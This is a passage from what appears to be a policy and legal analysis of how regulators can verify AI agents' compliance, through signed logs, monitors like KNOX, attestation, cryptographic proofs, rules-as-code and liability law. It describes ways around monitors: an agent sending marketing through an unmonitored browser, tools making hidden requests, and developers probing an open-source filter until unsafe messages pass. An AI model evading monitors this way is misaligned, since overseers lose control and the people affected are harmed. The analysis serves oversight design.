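Rhodes and Kang have tested a prototype on a single computer, though a large company's system would run across several. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, and a typical log of eight events took up about 1.1 kilobytes, excluding the documents and tool responses needed for a replay. They made 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway and 10,000 to tamper with the log, and the checker rejected all of them. These attacks break the rules that the checker looks for, so the result mainly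 confirms that the code works. It doesn't show how hard it would be to steal a signing key.

A certificate shows only that the agent stayed within its contract. An agent whose contract lets it email everyone in the database would get a valid certificate for doing so.

### Actions that never reach the log

Even a perfect log of one channel does not record actions taken through another. Suppose the monitor watches the shop agent's email tool, but the agent also has a web browser. The agent could log in to a newsletter service and send the marketing from there, and the email log would contain no violations. An employee could also export the mailing list and send the messages by hand.

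Rhodes and Kang treat completeness as an assumption about how a company runs its systems, because cryptography can't guarantee it. They prove that the log is complete if only the effector can make changes and it must wait for the recorder's confirmation before each one. A single leaked password breaks this condition. A regulator that relies on the log therefore also needs to inspect accounts and passwords to find out who and what can send email on the shop's behalf.

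*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) tested a monitor on 100 attempts to make forbidden requests to a computer's operating system, such as a request to open a file. The monitor stopped every request that the agent made through it. But tools can also make requests from inside their own code, where the monitor can't see them, and about half of these got through. When the researchers also restricted what the operating system would permit, all 100 attempts failed.

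A regulator can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that the deployer doesn't control. If a shop's log shows 9,000 marketing emails and its email provider billed it for 10,000, some emails bypassed the monitor. This works only for providers the regulator knows about. Complaints also help, because people who receive unlawful marketing can notice it without access to any log.

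### Tests run by an outsider

An authority can also pose as a customer. An inspector could open an account, decline marketing, ask the agent about a refund and see what messages arrive. This test needs no cooperation from the shop, and it covers routes the monitor misses.

Testing an agent through sample conversations can miss rare violations unless the sample is large. If the agent wrongly sends marketing after one conversation in 1,000, an inspector needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. By then the shop using the agent may have changed the model, and the results would apply only to the earlier version.

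The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. The Act doesn't specify what technology a sandbox should use, and KNOX is one proposal. Before the agent starts a task, a planning model lists the tool calls the task should require, and a monitor blocks any others. A second language model assesses whether each disclosure of personal data complies with the GDPR or with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The authority receives a signed record of every allowed and blocked action but never sees the model's weights.

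Duddu and colleagues tested this with three small open models as agents. Depending on the agent, the judge blocked 82% to 100% of the unlawful disclosures and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones. The tools returned placeholder responses, so the tests were much simpler than real use. Duddu and colleagues suggest that an authority could approve an agent if the monitor blocks few enough of its actions, but a low figure could also mean that the test tasks were easy.

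### Attestation that a check ran

The signed record in KNOX depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. When a program loads, the hardware computes the program's fingerprint and includes it in a signed statement. The regulator can compare this fingerprint with the approved monitor's. This lets a shop prove that it used the approved monitor without revealing its agent's instructions.

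Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They simulated a dishonest developer who changed the checking program, the signed statement or the agent's reply, and verification detected the change every time. Replies took 25% to 38% longer to generate. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one that could run the agent, but the difference is trivial for most businesses.

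A bigger problem is that the check itself may be unreliable. One of the programs Jin and colleagues attested was Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test. The attestation is just as valid for the 46% the filter missed. Because the filter is open source, a dishonest developer can also test unsafe messages against it until one gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their method as proof of safety.

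Attestation also requires the regulator to trust the chipmaker or cloud company. KNOX doesn't defend against somebody with physical access to the machine, and researchers have recently extracted secrets from protected hardware by tampering with its connection to memory. This matters when the deployer owns the machine, because the regulator has reason to doubt the deployer. A rented cloud server is probably safer in this respect.

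*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) distinguishes attesting an agent's platform from attesting its behavior, and calls this distinction a defining open problem. The hardware can identify the program it loaded, but an agent's next action also depends on the conversation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. For example, a shop could prove that every address in a mailing was on its consent list while keeping the list secret. The shop would first publish a fingerprint that fixes the list's contents. The regulator wouldn't have to trust a chipmaker, but it would have to trust the list, because the proof would still pass if the shop had added false consents before publishing the fingerprint. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) similarly contrasts zero-knowledge proofs, which depend on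 honest data, with Proof of Execution, which depends on an honest recorder.

Cryptographic proofs can also show that a particular AI model produced a particular text. Producing these proofs used to be much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handles 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one newer graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes more than 40 times as long as producing the text. The proof is about 140 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 19 seconds.

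Sable works only with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. This version's first choice of next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time, so the proof would apply to what customers receive only if the company gave them the altered version. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a private model's weights. Solberg therefore intends them for auditors and open models. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and works on a model with about 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof covers a single token.

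At these prices, occasional audits already look affordable. They would be most useful for catching a company that shows the auditor one model and runs another for its customers. They would help less with enforcing the marketing rule, because an email sent without consent is unlawful whichever model wrote it.

### Identifiers and registries

A payment network that refuses an agent's request needs to know who is responsible for the agent, and so does a customer who wants to complain about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. The EU will have a database of high-risk AI systems and their providers, but the paper points out that an entry has no connection to what the system does in use, and that most agents probably fall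 outside the database.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a proposal published in November 2026, begins with a registry that links every agent to a legally responsible person or company. The public entries contain no names, but the registrar knows who is behind each one and can disclose that identity when the law allows. The responsible person or company signs a machine-readable mandate that sets out what the agent may do. A monitor called the legal interlock checks each action against the mandate and can allow it, deny it, send it to a person, or pass it to a central service with more up-to-date information.

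Suppose a company tells its bank to pay a supplier abroad. The interlock of the bank's payments agent checks the amount against the agent's limit, the company's instruction and the contract between the two banks. The agent then presents a signed credential to the supplier's bank, whose own interlock also checks the payment. Each bank submits a signed record of which version of the rules it applied and what it decided, and software compares the two records. This is better evidence than one bank's log, because the two banks would have to collude to falsify it. But the comparison normally happens after the payment, unless the contract requires both interlocks to approve the payment first.

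Cancelling an agent's registration also cancels its credentials and those of any agents it created. A business that misses the cancellation may keep accepting the old credential, but only until it expires. The agent can still run and deal with anyone who doesn't check credentials. The scheme's benefit therefore depends on how many businesses refuse unregistered agents, and early adopters would get the least from it.

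Proof of Execution has a working prototype with published measurements, whereas Blycha and colleagues are still running simulations of their architecture on a supercomputer and have no results yet. They also haven't finished the technical specification for presenting credentials or written a formal account of the attacks the system should withstand. Nooriam, the company that develops the protocols, also controls their specification and certification, so a government might want an independent body to take over both before making registration compulsory.

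### Whether anyone can prove an agent safe

Some researchers want a proof about the AI system itself. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that testing can't give enough assurance about AI much more capable than people, because nobody can test every situation. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so they propose letting an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, then running the program only if a small, well-understood checker accepts the proof.

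*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) develops an approach that needs a world model and a safety specification. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

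Critics mostly accept that AI could get very good at writing proofs, but they doubt that anyone can write the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so its guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model connecting the symbols to the world. A shop could plausibly prove that its software never sends marketing without a matching entry in the consent database, because both are facts about software. To prove that its agent never misleads a customer, the shop would need a mathematical account of what customers believe and a definition of "mislead", and a better theorem prover would not supply either.

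Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete, and that it can include uncertainty, use pessimistic assumptions, or cover only a narrow task. This is a good answer for a case like the safe-distance rule, where only a few numbers are still in dispute. It seems much weaker for a general-purpose agent that reads and writes free text.

The proofs published in 2026 mostly cover the machinery around a model. For example, FlashProve has computer-checked proofs of its protocol, but its developers have only tested the programs that implement it, according to Solberg. Rhodes and Kang prove on paper that getting a certificate for a run that broke their guarantees requires forging a signature, breaking the hash function or exploiting a gap in how the company runs the system. There appears to be no comparable proof that a general-purpose agent is safe. Even if one existed, a regulator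 would still need something like attestation to know that the agent in the proof was the one serving customers.

### What authorities can demand now

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask for them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that some types of system have until 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't require signatures or any other protection against tampering, so a log could comply and still be weak evidence.

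Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. Nannini and colleagues describe European drafts on logging and human oversight, which the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

The shop's agent generally falls outside these duties, but the GDPR already requires a shop that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that consent was given. It also lets the data-protection authority demand information, carry out audits and get access to premises and equipment.

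The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, restrict its sale and fine the supplier up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the companies that supply models, while national authorities supervise most of the agents built on them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this division less clear, and that governments are struggling to pay for the expertise either job requires.

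US requirements are narrower. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits cover developers of the most advanced models, so they wouldn't cover a shop that uses one. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, added a section on generative AI to its 2026 oversight report. Rhodes and Kang note that it covers supervision, record-keeping and testing for agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

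The US standards agency NIST is working on agent identity through its cybersecurity centre. *Who Governs the Machine?* predicts that this project will produce guidance on attestation for agents used by companies. NIST's guidance is normally voluntary for private businesses unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

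## Who writes the official specification

Hardware attestation can show that a shop ran the approved monitor, but someone first has to decide what the monitor checks. For example, the monitor has to classify an order confirmation with a discount code at the bottom as either marketing or a service notice. If the law doesn't settle this, whoever writes the specification decides.

### Six possible authors

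| Author | What it knows best | What it gains by writing the code | Who can challenge its reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | What the law is meant to achieve | Results closer to its intentions | Courts, where a higher law applies |
| Regulator | Complaints and past cases | Easier enforcement | Courts, and firms during consultation |
| Standards body | Engineering practice | Influence for its members | The government that asked for the standard, and courts |
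| Industry association | Its members' data and systems | Lower costs and a reading its members like | The regulator, if it looks |
| Vendor | The software | Sales, and customers who can't easily leave | Customers, if they can see the code |
| Deployer | Its own tools and records | Freedom to pick a lenient reading | The regulator or a customer, usually afterwards |

Legislators have probably never thought about discount codes in order confirmations. The regulator may have received complaints about them, but it doesn't know how each shop's software sorts its messages. A retail association does know, and its members would like the discount to count as part of the service notice. A vendor can avoid the question by adding a setting that lets each shop choose between the two readings.

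The industry committee behind ISDA's derivatives code shows that regulated firms can agree on a workable interpretation of the rules. But firms have more incentive to skew the interpretation of conduct rules. A shop can make money from a narrow definition of marketing, while a bank gains little from reporting the wrong notional amount. A lenient interpretation is also harder to penalise once a whole industry has adopted it. For conduct rules, the regulator should probably choose the interpretation, with firms explaining their data and consumer groups supplying difficult test cases.

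### Standards under the AI Act

The EU has given much of this job to standards bodies. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as effective human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, and a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, drafts it. If the Commission approves the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

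Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work, but they have no vote and don't draft anything. The Commission can refuse a standard that falls short of the Act but otherwise has no power over the technical content. It describes standardisation as a private, "market driven" activity. Once a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. A consumer group would have to persuade one of them to object, or go to court.

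The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which said that a few large companies dominate the work. The group had asked for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

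Access to finished standards has improved. In March 2024, the EU's top court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release (Euronews, 2024). But drafts can still be confidential. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues could cite specific clauses from only one of the main AI standards because confidentiality rules covered the others.

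The work is also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. A code of practice covers those models, but following it doesn't create the same legal presumption.

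*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) identifies the first standard as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It concerns how a provider organises its work, so a program watching an agent could check very little of it. The drafts on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity matter more for agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the main surveys of attacks on agents came out too late to influence the cybersecurity draft they saw. They also cite the Future Society, a non-profit, which predicts that the standards won't fully address the risks from agents.

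### Three legal statuses

The effect of a specification depends on its legal status as well as its author. Code can be:

- Binding law, which a court applies directly. The following-distance formula in UN Regulation 157 is a small example, because it is part of the legal text. Some people would go much further and make a program the official version of a statute, with software generating the readable text from it.
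- Official guidance, which a government publishes alongside the law. If the two differ, the text prevails.
- A private interpretation, such as a shop's policy file, a vendor's product or ISDA's code. It has no authority beyond any contract that mentions it.

Harmonised standards fall between the first two. Following them is voluntary but brings the presumption of compliance, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that they form part of EU law.

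The OECD favours official guidance. In July 2026 it opened a consultation on "Law as Code", meaning executable versions of the law that the state authorises and shares as public infrastructure. The code would cover conditions, exceptions, time limits and legal consequences, each linked to the legal text behind it. The legal text would stay binding, and the code wouldn't decide individual cases. Where the law leaves room for judgment or discretion, the code would have to show this and not replace it with a fixed rule. As of early December 2026, the OECD does not appear to have published any results.

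The OECD's claim that such code would not affect how anyone interprets the law seems too strong. An official program that treats the discount email as a service notice will influence every shop that uses it, whatever its formal status.

Austria is considering the same approach. According to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026), a parliamentary committee voted on 30 September to ask the government for a report on publishing laws as both text and code. Here too the text would remain binding and people would still make the decisions that involve discretion. The resolution sets no deadline for the report. The Greens voted against the resolution, having proposed a full strategy with statutory protection against automated decisions. The full chamber was due to vote on 15 October.

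### When the code permits what the law forbids

Suppose a regulator publishes code that treats an order confirmation email as a service notice even if it contains a discount. Over two years, 300 shops use the code, and their agents send two million of these emails to people who never agreed to receive marketing. Then a customer sues, and the court rules that any offer turns a message into marketing.

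If the code was official guidance or private, the emails were unlawful when the shops sent them, because a court normally decides what the text meant all along. Shops that followed official guidance can argue for leniency because they used the regulator's own program, but shops that relied on private code have a weaker excuse.

If the code was binding law, the emails may have been lawful, and the customer would need a higher law that overrides the code. Here one exists, because the consent rule comes from EU law, which a national program can't change. Without a higher law, customers would lose a protection that the readable text seemed to give them, which is a good reason to keep the text binding.

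Legal status matters less before the ruling. In all three cases the monitors let the emails through, and the logs show perfect compliance. The dispute reaches a court only because one customer noticed the email, suspected it was unlawful and could afford to sue.

### The constitutional objection

The most thorough criticism of official code comes from COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. She has argued that code-driven law freezes the future because it fixes today's interpretation of the law for cases nobody has seen yet. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* develops this criticism for rules as code.

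Diver argues that written law depends on someone deciding what it means for a particular person, giving reasons, and defending them if that person objects. The delay this causes and the vagueness of the text are useful because they give people room to argue that their case is different. Someone who encodes the law as a program does most of this reasoning in advance, using a list of variables that supposedly covers everything relevant. The program then acts immediately. People affected by it may not realise that anyone has interpreted the law, let alone that they could dispute the interpretation.

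Normally one body writes a rule and an independent court decides what it means. If a government also writes the code, it controls both the rule and its interpretation, and it decides when a case goes to a human. Diver doesn't think court rulings fully solve this problem, because a judge who finds the code wrong writes a judgment in ordinary language, and then a programmer, probably one working for the government, interprets it and changes the code. Diver concludes that these systems should never have legal effect.

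Keeping the text binding answers only part of the criticism, because people tend to treat official output as correct. Diver cites a Child Poverty Action Group report on Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit. The report found that the law as coded in the digital system differed from the legislation, and that staff could not use workarounds such as accepting a claim early when fairness required it. The law was still ordinary text, but this didn't help claimants whom the software blocked.

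Lawmakers may also start to prefer rules that are easy to code. Danish policy already favours simple rules and unambiguous terms so that agencies can automate more decisions. A legislature that followed this approach everywhere might neglect protections that depend on judgment, such as a ban on misleading customers.

Diver accepts that logic checks can help people draft better laws. But the objection is serious for any program that can block an action or impose a penalty.

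### The reply from current practice

Defenders of official code can answer that firms already turn law into software, usually in private. Every shop with a monitor has decided what counts as marketing, and its customers can't see that decision. On this view, an official reading is easier to contest because it is public. A consumer group could find the line about discount codes and challenge it before anyone sends an email.

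The reply is persuasive on secrecy but weaker on variety. If 300 shops each interpret the regulation themselves, some will be stricter than others, and the differences may lead to complaints and court cases. If they all run the same official program, there are no differences to notice, so a mistake can last longer.

It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. A shop whose lawful email the monitor blocks usually has the resources to complain, and a trade association may help it, but a person who wrongly loses a benefit often lacks those resources. Official code therefore seems easier to justify for restricting businesses' agents than for deciding what individuals are entitled to, provided that customers can also challenge a reading of the rule that is too lenient.

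### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, is probably the best-known case of a government automating an unlawful rule. By law, many benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office only had annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

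Suppose a student has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefits, then works and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. The student's annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 per fortnight. The scheme would count A$1,000 as undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits and assign the student a debt. The student would then have to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

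Officials had used averaging before, but staff had done more checking. Automation removed most of that checking and greatly increased the number of cases. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from about 381,000 of them. A settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

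A published test case like the student's would have exposed the error at once, but the main problem was that the government used averaging despite warnings. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By early 2017 journalists had explained the method publicly, and that year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish the decisions, and the scheme continued for other people. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

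Robodebt therefore supports Diver's concern about who controls the software after a legal defeat. Once a tribunal had rejected the calculation, a duty to suspend it, or at least to have people review each case, would have helped more than publishing the code.

### Versions, tests and corrections

Official code also needs maintenance. Diver points out that it can fall behind amendments, court rulings and other laws that affect its meaning, while people continue to rely on its results. For the marketing rule, an invented history might look like this:

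| Version | Reason for the change | Emails affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release | Sent from 1 January 2027 |
| 1.1 | Bug fix: the code ignored withdrawn consent | Sent from 1 January 2027 |
| 2.0 | Amendment: consent expires after two years | Sent from 1 July 2029 |
| 2.1 | Court ruling: a discount makes a message marketing | Sent from 1 January 2027 |

An auditor who checks a March 2027 email in 2030 can't run only the latest version, because the bug fix and the court ruling apply to that email but the amendment doesn't. The code has to record the date each change in the law took effect as well as the date programmers coded it. The log should also record which version the shop used at the time, because a shop that relied on version 1.0 in good faith is different from one that ignored an update.

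A ruling can also make a new fact relevant. If the shop logged only the tool's name and not the email's text, nobody can tell which old confirmations contained a discount. Storing every message would solve this but require keeping more personal data, which the GDPR discourages.

The regulator should publish test cases with each version of the specification. In one case, for example, a customer consents to marketing on Monday, withdraws consent on Tuesday and gets marketing on Wednesday, so the result is a violation. A lawyer who can't read code can still dispute that result. The tests also catch new mistakes, because the programmers can rerun all of them after every change. But if the people who encode the rules write all the tests, they will probably repeat their own misreadings, so outsiders should be able to add cases.

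Someone also has to be responsible for corrections. At a minimum, the regulator needs a public list of known errors, a deadline for answering error reports and the power to withdraw a faulty rule quickly. It also has to decide in advance what agents should do after a withdrawal. Waiting for a person does little harm when an agent sends marketing email, but it could be dangerous when an agent orders medicines.

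### Linking a rule's start date to the cost of compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that some AI rules should take effect only when software can handle most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this condition an automatability trigger, and it is meant to reduce the risk of regulating too early and to protect small firms that can't afford large compliance departments.

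Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, AI models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this currently takes a lot of work by human experts. Under the sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds an automated test that:

- determines whether the law covers a model
- has false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each
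- is available to all regulated firms on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the exact error rates matter. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a test that meets both limits could still produce about as many false alarms as correct warnings. C-Trace might not qualify under a similar clause for marketing email, because missing data labels can easily push its error rate above 1%.

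Measuring the error rates also requires a set of cases with agreed answers. Whoever chooses those cases strongly influences what the rule means, even if the legislature wrote the text and a vendor wrote the software. Firms that expect to be regulated would have reason to argue that no test is good enough yet.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the cost savings would be hard to define and measure, and that a dangerous capability could arrive before the tool that makes the rule affordable. The trigger therefore seems better suited to paperwork and routine checks than to rules against severe harm. It also can't reduce costs that come from waiting, such as a required six-month delay before release.

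They also suggest that regulators could approve compliance tools and give firms that use them properly a benefit, such as fewer inspections or a presumption of compliance that the regulator can rebut. Harmonised standards have a similar effect, but here a vendor's software would replace the published document. They would deny the benefit to firms that mislead the tool, and suggest approving tools only if several vendors offer them. Competition would keep prices down, but vendors might also compete to offer the most lenient reading of the rules that the regulator will accept.

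## Who is liable when a checked agent causes harm

Suppose a law forbids AI agents to sell a customer any product with an ingredient on that customer's allergy record. The regulator publishes official code for the rule, including a list of alternative names for each allergen. A provider builds a sales agent with another company's monitor inside it, and an online shop uses the agent to sell skin creams. A customer with a recorded peanut allergy buys a cream that the agent picked and ends up in hospital. This could have happened in four ways:

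- The shop had switched the check off during a busy weekend.
- The monitor failed to recognise "arachis oil", another name for peanut oil, although the official list includes it.
- The monitor applied the official list correctly, but the list left out arachis oil.
- The cream contained no peanut, and every check correctly passed. But the cream reacted with a medicine that the customer had mentioned in the chat, and no rule covered that.

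EU product liability law covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal files, but not privacy infringements or purely financial losses. Someone who received the unlawful marketing email described in earlier sections would have to claim under other laws, such as the GDPR.

### What a pass or a fail proves

According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, US courts usually treat breaking a safety rule as negligence in itself but following one only as evidence of reasonable care, because they see safety standards as minimums. Critics wanted compliance to count for more, but the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, largely kept the traditional approach for products.

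Some courts give compliance no weight. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that evidence of compliance with safety standards is inadmissible in strict liability cases, which don't depend on whether the maker was careless (Mundy, 2023). In such a case, a jury might never hear that the monitor approved the sale.

Passing the check is also weaker evidence than complying with the law, because the records or the code may be wrong. A failed check can be very damaging evidence. If the log shows that the monitor flagged the cream and an employee overrode it, the shop can hardly argue that it didn't know about the danger.

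### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It counts software as a product. Its preamble, printed in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that this includes software running in the cloud and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

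A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, but a court must presume one if:

- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

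The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the preamble, leaving out a log required by law also triggers the first presumption, so a provider can't improve its position by recording less than it should.

Following the rules gives a manufacturer only limited protection. A court takes safety requirements into account, but compliance with legal requirements is a full defence only if it was, in the preamble's words, "precisely the reason" for the defect.

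The directive applies to products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to write it into national law. Many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and another twelve, including Germany and Italy, as having drafts. Austria's justice ministry published a draft on 23 October, but according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, there was no government bill after the consultation closed on 12 November. Customers in countries that miss the deadline may have trouble using the new rules, because a directive normally can't be enforced directly against a private company.

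The old rules still cover older products. But under the preamble, a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update could bring an older agent under the new rules.

The table shows the most plausible claims in each version of the allergy case, assuming that the new rules apply.

| What went wrong | Provider | Shop | Monitor vendor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check switched off | Product liability, if the agent made this too easy | Negligence; perhaps product liability | Unlikely | Unlikely |
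| Ingredient missed | Product liability | Negligence, if it ignored earlier errors | Product liability | Unlikely |
| Official list wrong | Product liability, unless the law left no choice | Negligence, if it knew of the gap | Product liability, with more defences | Possible, but immunity may prevent it |
| Harm not foreseen | Product liability, unless nobody could have discovered the defect | Negligence, if careful staff would have noticed | Unlikely | Unlikely |

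### The shop switched the check off

The shop is the obvious defendant because it broke a safety rule, and it would probably face a negligence claim. Using the agent doesn't by itself make the shop a manufacturer under the directive, but the shop could become one by presenting the agent as its own product or by substantially modifying it.

Switching off an allergy check clearly increases the risk. But unless product safety rules set their own test, a change is substantial only if it also alters the product's original performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. A provider that built an off switch presumably foresaw its use.

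This helps the shop but could leave the provider liable. The directive takes into account foreseeable use, including some misuse, so an agent that lets any employee disable the allergy check without a warning might be defective. The provider would then owe the customer full compensation, even though the shop's decision contributed to the injury, and could try to recover some of the money from the shop.

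### The monitor missed the ingredient

All monitors make some labelling errors, so the vendor will argue that one miss doesn't make its product defective. But when a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the directive requires a court to consider its failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective. The vendor's argument would be stronger if the monitor had missed an unusual misspelling instead of a name on the official list.

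The customer can claim the full amount from either the provider or the vendor, and those two then settle it between themselves. If the vendor is a small company, its contract can protect it from the provider's claim, but not from the customer's.

If the provider had used a free open-source monitor written by volunteers, the volunteers would owe nothing and the provider would still be liable. Providers therefore have good reason to test a free monitor as carefully as one they pay for.

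A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by not reading the label. This customer has a good answer, because they told the shop about the allergy so that it wouldn't sell them products like this one.

### The official code was wrong

The defence for defects caused by legal requirements would probably fail here, because the law required the agent to block everything on the list but didn't forbid it to block more. The provider could have made the agent block arachis oil too, so compliance didn't cause the defect.

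The defence would be much stronger if the law had also required agents to sell anything not on the list, for example to stop shops from turning away customers with allergies. A regulator that wants firms to do more than the official code requires should therefore state that the code is a minimum. Voluntary guidance probably gives no defence, because the firm was free not to follow it.

The vendor has an extra defence. A component maker isn't liable if the defect came from the main manufacturer's design or instructions, so the vendor may avoid liability if the provider told it to use only the official list.

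If these defences succeed, the customer may get nothing from the companies. The directive covers products supplied commercially, so the regulator is hard to sue under it. According to the preamble, "the mere source code of software" isn't a product.

Many states are also immune from some claims. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by Cullen O'Keefe and others, illustrates this with an imaginary AI prison warden in the US that unlawfully withholds a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. He can't sue the AI warden because it isn't a legal person, and the state itself may be immune.

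Governments can also publish official code with a disclaimer. The EU already does this with legal texts. It warns on its website that the consolidated version of this directive has no legal effect and that EU institutions accept no liability for its contents.

The best argument for making the state pay is that only the state can correct the official code. Liability would give it a reason to test the code properly and fix errors quickly. But taxpayers would cover an industry's losses, and a government afraid of claims might publish no code, leaving each company to write its own.

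A reasonable compromise would make the state liable for code it forces companies to use and for known errors it fails to correct. Robodebt, where the Australian government kept using an unlawful calculation after a tribunal had rejected it, is a good argument for the second part. Companies that use voluntary code would remain responsible for checking it.

The directive also lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to hold liable, preferably without using public money. A small levy on companies that use the official code could pay for one.

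### Every check passed

The customer has a decent claim against the provider even though the agent followed every rule. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The customer had also told the agent about the medicine.

The provider could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the provider knew. It would fail if the medical literature already described the reaction between the cream and the medicine.

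The directive lets countries restrict this defence. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that national drafts already differed on the defence, compensation for non-financial harm, and disclosure of evidence. Customers with the same injury could therefore get different results in different countries.

A negligence claim against the shop depends on what counts as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. On this view, the court should ask what a careful shop assistant would have done after hearing about the medicine.

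AI agents might also have to do better than people. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to compare an agent's injury rate with the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same kind of work. For example, if shop assistants and agents together cause five injuries per million sales and this agent causes eight, its behavior would count as unreasonable.

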